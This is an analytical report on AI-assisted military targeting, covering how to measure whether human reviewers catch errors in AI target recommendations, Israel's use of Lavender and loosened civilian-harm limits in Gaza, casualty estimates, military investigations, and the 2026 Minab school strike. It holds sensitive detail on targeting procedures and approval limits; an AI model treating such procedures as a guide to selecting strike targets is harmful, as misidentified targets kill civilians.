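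The participants were West Point cadets, future officers who were not experienced targeting staff either. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests of sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. They also suggest experiments with whole teams, because standing orders can require staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst who approves a bad target under such orders is following instructions, so training the analyst would not help.

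One of Shereshevsky's concerns would remain even if reviewers caught every error. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require an armed force to attack all of them, and in the past many escaped because nobody had time to find them. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit. Reviewers could correctly judge every target to be lawful while the campaign destroyed far more than before.

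### Planting errors to measure review

An armed force could directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known mistakes to their normal work. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags. For a strike cell, an independent team would prepare target files with realistic faults, such as a barracks that has become a school or a suspect who has given his phone to his brother. The team would mix these with real recommendations and with files it had already confirmed as sound. A technical block would have to keep every planted file from reaching anyone who could order a strike.

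The system would log what each reviewer opened, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer approved the target. The planted mistakes give the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject. The confirmed files give the false-rejection rate, *r*, the share of sound targets that they reject. With the overall rejection rate for real recommendations, *R*, analysts could then estimate *e*, the share of real recommendations that are wrong:

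*R* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*, so *e* = (*R* − *r*) ÷ (*c* − *r*)

Suppose that reviewers reject 60 per cent of planted errors, 5 per cent of correct files and 10.5 per cent of real recommendations. The formula gives an error rate of 10 per cent, so 100 of every 1,000 real recommendations would be wrong. Reviewers would stop 60 of these and approve 40. They would also reject 45 correct recommendations, leaving 895 approved targets. About 4.5 per cent of those would be mistakes, a figure that could not be calculated from the rejection rate alone.

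If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overestimate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. Small tests are also imprecise. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 planted errors and about 21 with 20. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder, which would inflate the measured catch rate, but the extra care could save lives if testing were continuous.

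Exercises are the safest way to start testing reviewers, but they lack the pressure of war. Replaying closed wartime files at their original pace would recreate more of that pressure. Testers could also remove real information from the files, such as a clinic across the road from an ammunition warehouse, to see whether reviewers notice when the software omits something. They could assign files at random to compare reviewers who see the software's label first with those who see it last or not at all, and to find out what a second reviewer adds.

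The Pentagon could run such a test and report the results without revealing any target, since the useful results are a few percentages. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting. A precise figure to request would be the share of bad targets that reviewers reject when working at wartime pace. Officials should also have to give that figure for reviewers working without the software. If reviewers reject 60 per cent of bad targets with the software and 80 per cent without it, the software is making them worse at review.

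## Gaza: review times and approval limits after October 2023

The fullest public testimony about checking AI-generated targets in wartime comes from Israeli officers who served in the Gaza war. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. That day the Israeli military raised the number of civilians its officers could put at risk in a single strike. About two weeks later, by the officers' account, it let them act on Lavender's recommendations with very little checking. The two changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

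### Twenty seconds a target

The six intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024 described a check that would miss most of the software's mistakes. For suspected junior members, officers had to confirm only that the person was a man, because the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said hearing the person's voice was enough to confirm this. He spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

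This check would catch a suspect's phone that his wife now used, but not one he had passed to a son or brother, which B. said was the usual cause of Lavender's mistakes. Officers knew that about one selection in ten was wrong. But they were not required to read the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone, and sources said their superiors in effect asked them to treat its choice as an order. If so, officers lacked the authority, as well as the time and information, to reject a bad recommendation.

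Some of the officers defended the practice. One said a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error". B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s view is a reasonable argument for letting software find suspects, but not against having a calmer colleague check who was using the phone.

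The shortage of time for reviewing targets was partly a choice. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for targets. A team of 300 officers working 12 hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list in just over ten days. The 300 is an assumption and the officers had other work, but a proper check would probably have delayed the strikes by weeks rather than years.

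At least eight officers told Kingsley that practice also differed between units. Some units confirmed a suspect as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

### The military's account of review

In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants and said that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions the military has set. Under international law, members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets. The IDF says this policy did not change during the war.

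The IDF also says in the statement that commanders assess each target individually, not by category, weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians using the information available at the time. It says that they do not strike if the harm would be excessive, and that staff choose a weapon after considering the building, its surroundings and nearby infrastructure. The IDF calls unguided bombs standard weaponry in developed militaries. It says that aircraft systems calculate a precise release point for them, and that a "clear majority" of its munitions are guided. It rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that Hamas endangers civilians by placing fighters and weapons in homes, schools and hospitals, and that the IDF investigates exceptional incidents thoroughly.

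These accounts may conflict partly because practice differed from the rules. The military told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. But some units could skip an independent check even if a directive required it, and only their logs could show how many did. The claim about weapons is also partly compatible with outside estimates. In December 2023, American intelligence estimated that about 45 per cent of air-dropped munitions were unguided, which means a slim majority were guided.

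The claim of individual assessment is harder to accept for junior suspects. An officer in a target operations room told +972 Magazine that a fixed number of permitted civilian deaths applied to all of them and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF acknowledged to Kingsley that it changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but maintains that its methods were lawful in a conflict it calls unprecedented.

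### Who could approve a strike

Israeli rules sort strikes by the number of civilians they may endanger: none, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the high command made the 20-civilian limit standard. Kingsley documents the changes using military orders and officers' accounts.

| Date | Civilians a strike could endanger | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Mid-ranking officers had much less freedom than later |
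| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20, even for the lowest-ranking fighters | Mid-ranking officers, or senior commanders near sensitive sites such as schools |
| 5 November 2023 | Up to 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops | Special permission above 10 |
| Late January 2024 | Up to 10 in most strikes | Special permission for nearly all deadlier strikes, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

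A separate order on 8 October let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a precautionary cap, but Michael Schmitt, a West Point scholar, told Kingsley that officers might read it as a quota. The high command removed the cap two days later.

The sources who spoke to +972 Magazine gave different limits on expected civilian harm in strikes on junior suspects. One said the limit was 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home, and later rose again. Some units may have used limits below the ceiling in the general order. By comparison, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to harm 15 civilians.

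When the target was one of a few Hamas leaders, senior generals or politicians approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. A source told +972 Magazine that the military accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill one brigade commander, Ayman Nofal, whose location it knew only roughly. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on interviews with 15 intelligence officers, reports that forces bombarded residential areas when they could not tell where in the tunnels a commander was hiding.

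Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026) reports that Israeli military lawyers' rulings on the law of targeting bind commanders, unlike the advice of American military lawyers. But an officer told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military's international law department had given "sweeping approval" to the higher limits. If the lawyers considered the resulting deaths lawful, their power to object would not have prevented them.

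The military loosened other safeguards on the same day. It made "roof knocks", small warning shots that give residents time to leave, optional, and officers then rarely used them. In August 2014, Israel had targeted the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, after phone calls to neighbours and a roof knock. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. Kingsley reports that on 10 October 2023 an aircraft dropped a one-ton guided bomb on his siblings' home without warning, killing him and 20 relatives, the youngest a two-month-old boy. Warnings can let the target escape along with the residents, and under the new rules the military gave more priority to killing the target. Nothing published suggests that AI selected al-Najjar.

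The limits probably mattered more to the death toll than Lavender's errors did. An officer described a typical house to +972 Magazine as one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the military bombs 100 such houses, kills everyone inside, and has misidentified the suspect in ten of them:

- Fighters killed: 90
- Civilians killed: 10 misidentified men + 1,000 other people = 1,010
- Civilians saved by perfect review: 10 men + 100 people living with them = 110

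Reviewers who caught every mistake would have prevented 11 per cent of the civilian deaths. A limit of five would have stopped all 100 strikes, provided officers knew how many people were at home.

### Estimating who was inside

Often they did not know. In the most careful checks, officers hacked a suspect's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. For most low-ranking targets early in the war they used a rough model instead, 17 soldiers and officials told Kingsley. It compared phone and internet use in each of Gaza's 620 sectors with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that people had left a given building at the same rate as its neighbourhood:

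people expected in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still there

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If the model had shown a fifth of the neighbourhood remaining (a hypothetical share, though most people had left), it would have predicted about three people in the house, which would have passed every limit above zero. But relatives had moved in and 52 people were inside. The two surviving brothers count at least 42 dead.

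The forecasts also went out of date. Eight officers said hours often passed between the forecast and the strike. In one case the gap was seven hours, and the bomb killed two women after the target, a money changer, had left.

Starting in November, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts asked for more drone surveillance. The military did little for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments that Kingsley cites. Officers could not easily learn from mistakes because the military rarely counted the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

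### The casualty evidence

Gaza's Health Ministry put the number of dead at more than 73,000 by August 2026, according to *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026). The true figure is probably higher. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 2,000 households, which Cyprus Mail (2026) describes as the first independent population survey of mortality in Gaza. The study estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, while the ministry had recorded 49,090, about two-thirds as many, according to *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll above 75,000 in first 16 months* (The New Arab, 2026).

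The IDF says that Hamas controls Gaza's Health Ministry and that the ministry's data is "replete with inconsistencies and false determinations", in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald. But *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, an October 2025 paper, cites several studies that found no systematic over-reporting, and +972 Magazine reports that the Israeli military has relied almost entirely on the ministry's figures. The results of a survey of aid workers' families, in Doctors Without Borders' *Palestine*, matched the ministry's data. Almost half of the dead in those families were children, though medical staff and their relatives are not a random sample of Gaza's population.

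The share of civilians is less certain than the total, because the ministry does not separate them from fighters. Spagat and colleagues estimate that women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 per cent of violent deaths, or 42,200 people. The other 33,000 were men of working age, some of whom were fighters. If nobody in the first group fought, the civilian share depends on how many of these men did:

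civilian share = 1 − (fighters killed ÷ 75,200)

If all 33,000 men were fighters, 56 per cent of the dead were civilians. If half were, the civilian share is 78 per cent, and if a third were, it is 85 per cent. Disputes over the civilian share are therefore mostly about how many of these men were fighters. Lavender's definition of a militant matters here too, because a military that counts a civil defence worker as a Hamas operative when it selects him as a target may count him as a dead fighter afterwards.

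Age and sex are easier to compare across wars. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* compares deaths in the first 20 days of this war with deaths in four earlier wars. The percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| War | Deaths analysed | Women and girls | Children under 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 1,391 | 15% | 16% |
| 2012 | 167 | 13% | 15% |
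| 2014 | 2,185 | 22% | 19% |
| 2021 | 233 | 25% | 19% |
| 7–26 October 2023 | 6,745 | 43% | 34% |

Women and girls make up about half of Gaza's population, so by October 2023 their share of the dead was close to what it would be if the bombs had killed residents at random. Strikes on family homes would have this effect even if every strike killed the intended man. In the first month, more than half of the dead belonged to 1,340 families, according to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times the number of such strikes in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere.

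### Why the comparison cannot isolate AI

Too much changed between 2021 and 2023 to attribute the jump in civilian harm to any one cause. Besides adopting new software and approval limits, the military widened its definition of a target, dropped most warnings and used heavier bombs. Weapons of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions it dropped in the first two weeks. It fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months. Gaza was crowded in all of these wars, so density alone cannot explain the jump, but displacement put more people in each remaining house, which made each strike more dangerous.

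Israel already used AI to produce targets in the 11-day war of May 2021, under the older limits, and that war killed about 21 people a day, compared with about 337 a day in the first 20 days of the 2023 war. Those 20 days ended less than a week after the military gave general approval for Lavender's lists, so the rise in deaths among women and children had probably begun before the approval. Both facts suggest that AI alone did not cause the increase, but they are weak evidence because the two wars had very different aims, and because officers were using Gospel, and Lavender as an auxiliary tool, from the start of the 2023 war. The officers' dates also conflict. One said that mass strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said that, a few weeks into the war, the tracking lists expanded to everyone Lavender had marked.

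The military lowered its limits in November 2023 and January 2024, but over the same months its use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month to fewer than 2,500. Either change could have reduced deaths, so it is unclear whether the lower limits did.

AI and looser limits may also have multiplied each other's effects. Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine named both as likely contributors to the early destruction, and some insiders told the reporters whose account appeared in the NZ Herald that automation had made the higher civilian toll possible. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes that kill one civilian each:

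- Five times as many strikes: 500 deaths
- Five times as many deaths per strike: 500 deaths
- Both changes together: 2,500 deaths

Each change alone adds 400 deaths, but together they add 2,400. The remaining 1,600 result from the combination and can't be attributed to AI or to the limits alone. Permission to bomb every junior militant at home would have had little effect without a way to find tens of thousands of them. A long list of names would have been far less deadly under the old limits. The list could even have made restraint easier, since an officer who called off a strike had, in one source's words, "another 36,000 waiting".

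To separate the causes, researchers would need a record of each strike showing how the target was found, how many deaths staff predicted, which limit applied and how many people died. The military has much of this information, but it seldom counted the deaths.

### What happens after a strike

The Israeli military examines suspected violations through its General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, which it set up in 2014 after the Turkel Commission, a public inquiry. According to Just Security, a major general leads the mechanism, and its specialists in intelligence, targeting and weapons work outside the operational units. Soldiers must cooperate, and the law keeps the findings privileged so that soldiers speak openly. The mechanism passes its findings to military lawyers, who may close the case or order a criminal investigation by the military police. Commanders can also reprimand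 or dismiss people without a finding of a crime.

A civilian's death does not normally start a criminal investigation. The IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024) explains that lawful attacks also kill civilians, so most cases need fact-finding first. This approach is legally correct, but it makes mistaken identity easy to miss. If the military bombs the wrong man at home and records him as a militant, the strike looks like any other with civilian casualties until someone checks who he was.

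After the Gaza operations of 2014, 2018–19 and 2021, the mechanism received 664 incidents, of which 41 led to criminal investigations and one to a prosecution, according to the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din. Dan Owen, who works for the group, argues in *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (2026) that the preliminary stage gives evidence time to disappear. In the current war, the military had referred 1,456 incidents by August 2024 and completed 11, according to records described in Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*.

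Two years later the total had reached about 150, or roughly six a month. At that rate the other 1,300 would take almost 19 years. The queue may be much shorter, because a quick first look can close many cases. The Jerusalem Post reported more than 1,000 preliminary reviews, of which about 350 had gone on to deeper examination. Even if only those 350 counted, finishing them would take nearly three more years.

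Just Security reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had indicted ten soldiers during the war and courts had convicted two. One conviction was for theft and the other for mistreating detainees. According to Firstpost, 52 of the 74 criminal investigations open by August 2024 concerned detainees. The small number of convictions alone does not prove a cover-up, since an honest mistake in war is usually not a crime. But investigations and prosecutions this slow could hardly have corrected how officers checked targets in autumn 2023.

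On 19 August 2026 the military announced decisions on five well-known cases. It opened criminal investigations into the killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab, her relatives and two paramedics, and into the killing of 15 people, including medics, at Tel al-Sultan. It declined to investigate three attacks that had killed aid workers. Owen calls the announcement a publicity stunt that helps Israel argue against prosecution by the International Criminal Court. The Just Security explainer takes no position on the decisions. It describes the system as sound in design and unusually independent of commanders, but leaves open whether it works in practice.

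Two of the closed cases show how review can fail without any reported use of AI. In April 2024 Israeli forces tracked vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen for about half an hour, believing that they carried Hamas fighters. That was about 90 times as long as B. spent on a Lavender suspect, but nobody obtained the information that would have stopped the attack. According to the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), staff tried to reach the charity to check but could not, and the strikes killed seven aid workers. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. Two months earlier, troops had shelled a building in Khan Yunis without up-to-date information showing that it belonged to Doctors Without Borders, killing two women.

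None of the five decisions concerned the bombing of a suspected militant's home, the kind of strike for which officers say they used Lavender.

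## The Minab school strike: AI, old data or missing staff?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed about 156 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the official American target database still described it that way. The school had stood in the same place for about a decade, and at least one American analyst had noticed changes there. There was therefore far more time to check this target than in Gaza, where Israeli officers often had seconds to check a suspect they had never heard of.

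Commentators have blamed the strike on AI, old data and the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-protection staff. The evidence is strongest for old data, but it doesn't fully explain the strike, because commanders reportedly knew the intelligence behind their target list was out of date and approved the targets anyway.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school was apparently part of the IRGC navy's compound before 2013, according to the blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, so the whole site would have been a lawful target then. Newser, summarizing press coverage, reports that by 2015 walls separated the school from the base and satellite images showed a playground. Albergotti adds that the school had its own entrance and appeared in Iranian business listings.

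The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

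It is uncertain how clear the note was. The Decoder's headline says the note identified a school, but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes at the site. A 24 July letter to Hegseth, released by Senator Kaine's office (2026), says the analyst raised concerns about whether the building was still part of a base. The difference matters because an officer could more easily delay acting on a note about new walls than one about a primary school.

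Minab was one case of a known problem with target data. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

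The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command (CENTCOM) created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, says the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, some four years after the walls went up, and probably already showed the playground. Newer images might not have helped unless someone also questioned why a supposed naval building had a playground.

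Accounts differ on what the Americans thought they were hitting. Newser reports that, according to people familiar with the operation, the target file listed the building as a factory, possibly because someone had confused it with a nearby arms depot. UN investigators concluded that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

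These versions are compatible, since planners may have had an old file on the building and a newer report about the commander. But they point to different remedies. If the school was listed as a factory or a naval building, a corrected database entry would have shown that it was a school. If planners were targeting a commander, they would also have needed to check whether he was there and decide whether killing him could justify attacking a school full of children.

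### The warnings before the strike

In July, CNN reported that, according to three sources, senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The targets went onto a strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said that commanders had bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (CNN, carried by the local broadcaster KEYT).

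These sources are anonymous, and the alerts are not public. It is unclear whether an alert appeared on the school's own file or covered a large part of the list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but nobody has established whether the school was among them.

Even if all 1,000 first-day targets had needed a fresh four-hour review, fifty analysts working ten hours a day would have finished rechecking the list in eight days. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they largely created the time pressure on these fixed targets themselves.

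### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) describes the UN mission's reconstruction, in which two missiles hit the school a short time apart between 10.30 and 11.30. The first struck the lower floor. Children moved upstairs, and the second struck the upper floor, killing many of them.

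Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that neither Iran nor Israel has any. President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, according to ProPublica.

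The UN mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself, and other investigators found the strikes across the base similarly precise. Wes Bryant, the former head of civilian-harm assessment at the Pentagon's protection centre, studied the satellite images and called the hits "picture perfect". TribLive reports that he thought the most likely cause was misidentification, meaning that forces attacked the building without realising it might hold many civilians.

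Counts of the damage differ because investigators counted different things. The UN mission found seven detonation points across the school and the base, and Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight. Amnesty International counted 12 damaged structures in the compound besides the school. One of the impacts Human Rights Watch identified was on the roof of a medical clinic. Clinics normally belong on a no-strike list too, so the records for more than one building may have been wrong. Planners may have been using years-old information about the whole compound.

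### How many people died

The more detailed counts put the number of dead at 156 or 157. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, gave a figure of 156, made up of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Those categories add up to 155, so one person is unaccounted for. CNN's report on the UN findings, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), also gives at least 156 dead, and Amnesty International uses the same total.

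Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, identifying victims by name and rebuilding family trees to link siblings and parents. Shalev also cites a count of 157, including 123 children, from "independent investigators". This is more likely to be Airwars' count than the UN mission's, though some readers have attributed it to the mission. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission attributes at least 178 deaths to two strikes. Of those, 22 were in a separate attack on the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

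Early figures were higher. Iranian officials in Geneva said in March that 168 children had died (Reuters, 2026), and Iranian authorities gave The New York Times a total of at least 175 (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials in Geneva, March (Reuters) | Not given | 168 |
| Iranian state media (The New Arab) | 182, including 14 teachers | 168 |
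| Iranian state media (Associated Press) | 168 | "Most" |
| Iranian authorities, March (Human Rights Watch) | At least 175 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor (Shalev) | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators, probably Airwars (Shalev) | 157 | 123 |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children early on. The later counts are more reliable because they are based on names or a breakdown of the victims. If 120 of the 170 to 264 pupils present were killed, that is between 45 and 71 per cent of the children in the building.

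### Did AI put the school on the list?

Reports from the first weeks after the strike disagree about AI's role. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But Klare also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", not new technology.

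Both descriptions could be true. If Maven pulled existing entries from the target database and ranked them, the list would be AI-generated but contain a mistake that people had made years before. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that something like this happened. In that account, the compound already had an identification number and was recorded in the database as a valid target, and software may have helped assemble the list without introducing the error.

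Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, went further in March. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images. They said AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. News of the 2019 note later undercut part of this account, because a human analyst had noticed that the site had changed, but the military's databases did not pass the warning on to the people choosing targets.

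The military already had AI that might have caught the error, which also complicates the claim that AI would have caught it. Albergotti reports that reviewers who notice something odd about a target can have computer-vision software compare old and new images, pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer with outdated information had little reason to be suspicious, and so would not have requested the comparison. The software would have been more useful if it had run on every target automatically.

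Some targeting experts want exactly that, with an automatic check of each target against public services such as Google Maps. Its value would depend on how many false alarms it raised. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are really schools or clinics, and that the software catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others:

- Protected sites flagged: 80% of 5 = 4
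- Genuine targets flagged: 10% of 995 = about 100
- Files for people to recheck: about 104

About 96 per cent of the flags would be false alarms, but 20 analysts spending an hour on each file would finish in a little over five hours and find four of the five protected sites. That would be a good use of their time, provided that commanders did not bypass these flags too. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has announced a similar AI initiative, but nobody has published a test of such software on pre-strike images of Minab.

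AI could also have contributed indirectly, by making it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day. A commander who could attack only 100 would have had more analysts for each file and might have left an ageing naval compound for later. But the school was part of a fixed site that the United States had probably listed for years, and a large opening attack was possible before Maven, although on a smaller scale. To test whether AI contributed in this way, investigators would need to know when the school's file was added to the strike list and how many files the same staff handled that week.

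CNN reported that the platform warned its users that the file was out of date, and that senior officers overrode the warning. If that account is correct, officers' reliance on the software to flag outdated files is a poor explanation for the Minab strike. Overriding a correct warning is closer to the opposite of automation bias.

### Which checks could have stopped it

A strike on a planned target goes through several checks. At Minab, most of them either relied on the faulty record or would have worked only if someone had already doubted it.

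| Check | What happened at Minab | Would it have stopped this strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the database | The analyst's note stayed in a separate tool | Very probably, if the correction identified a school |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Commanders reportedly bypassed them | Probably, if the recheck used new evidence |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Unclear whether anyone requested it | Perhaps |
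| No-strike list | No public sign that the school was on it | Only if someone had entered the school |
| Legal review | Lawyers scrutinise such lists, but no record is public | Unlikely without a corrected file |
| Collateral damage estimate | Not public | Perhaps, through the buildings next door |
| Final check 24 to 48 hours before | Unclear whether reviewers compared images | Perhaps |
| Civilian-protection staff | Cuts had removed most of them | Plausibly, but unproven |

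Correcting the database comes first because that would have removed the error from every later check. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the target list if they had known it was a school. Linking the analyst's tool to the database would not have been enough on its own, because staff who had already reviewed the building several times without changing the entry might also have left the note unread.

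American doctrine makes intelligence vetting optional, as the first section explained. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but nobody outside the military knows whether that included formal vetting. Even if it did, the agency that supplied the outdated data could also have been the one asked to vet it. Another analyst there might have searched the tool that held the 2019 note, or might only have confirmed what the database said.

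The no-strike list alone could not make up for the error, because a search for school codes would have missed a school coded as a naval building. A strict rule on who may approve strikes near schools would not have helped either, because officers apply such a rule only when they know that a school is there.

The collateral damage estimate might have caught the mistake, even though it takes the target's identity for granted. Airwars reports that the attack also hit a pharmacy next to the school. An analyst drawing a hazard area around the aimpoint should have checked the neighbouring buildings on recent images, and could have noticed a playground in the middle of the picture. If the analysts' images were seven years old, they were far older than the 90-day limit in the 2015 rules, though those rules may have changed since.

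Nobody could have caught the mistake at the last moment. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates planners have chosen, so no pilot was looking at the schoolyard. The second missile followed too soon for anyone to assess what the first had hit.

Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field left moribund by two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. That shortage began well before the 2025 cuts and affected the ordinary targeting staff, whose job was to keep files such as Minab's up to date.

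### Would civilian-protection staff have found the school?

Former members of the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme told ProPublica they believe they could have caught the mistake, because they would have begun checking no-strike lists months before the war. The school had a separate entrance, a playground and a public listing, and an adviser looking up civilian sites in Minab would not have started by assuming the building was naval. Central Command's leaders had warned in 2025 that the cuts would make such mistakes more likely.

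The database entry was already wrong when the programme began in 2022 and stayed wrong through the years when the programme had most of its staff, which weakens the case for blaming missing staff. The programme's defenders can answer that no office checks every building in the Middle East in peacetime, and that the staff would have focused on Iran once planners received their orders. That is reasonable, but their argument then depends on work that nobody had yet done.

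Commanders also might not have listened. If they bypassed alerts in their own software to save time, they might have dismissed an adviser's request for more time too. A specific warning would have been harder to ignore. Much of the target list relied on old files, but a warning that one building was a primary school with about 200 children in it would have identified a target the military had no reason to want to hit, and few officers would knowingly have approved that strike.

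So the staff would have had a fair chance of preventing this strike, probably a better one than a lawyer or commander reading the finished file. No public document shows that they had looked at the Minab site or that, before the cuts, anyone planned to. The maps that civilian environment teams made before 2025 could help to settle whether the loss of staff mattered. If one of them marked the school, the cuts may have removed the people who would have passed that information on. If none did, the argument that the staff could have prevented the strike depends on what they would have found in 2026.

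### The UN mission's legal finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three outside experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that in the Minab strike the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It reached the same conclusion about the strike on a sports centre and homes in Lamerd, though CENTCOM denies carrying out that strike.

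The mission called the strike "indiscriminate" because of the choice of target, although the missile hit the building it was aimed at. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It wrote that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military objective (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

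A failure to verify a target can breach the law of war without being a crime. The mission went further because it thought the failure was more than negligence. By its account, the United States acted recklessly because it knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" when it aimed at the school and went ahead anyway. Recklessness does not require that the Americans knew the building was a school or meant to kill children.

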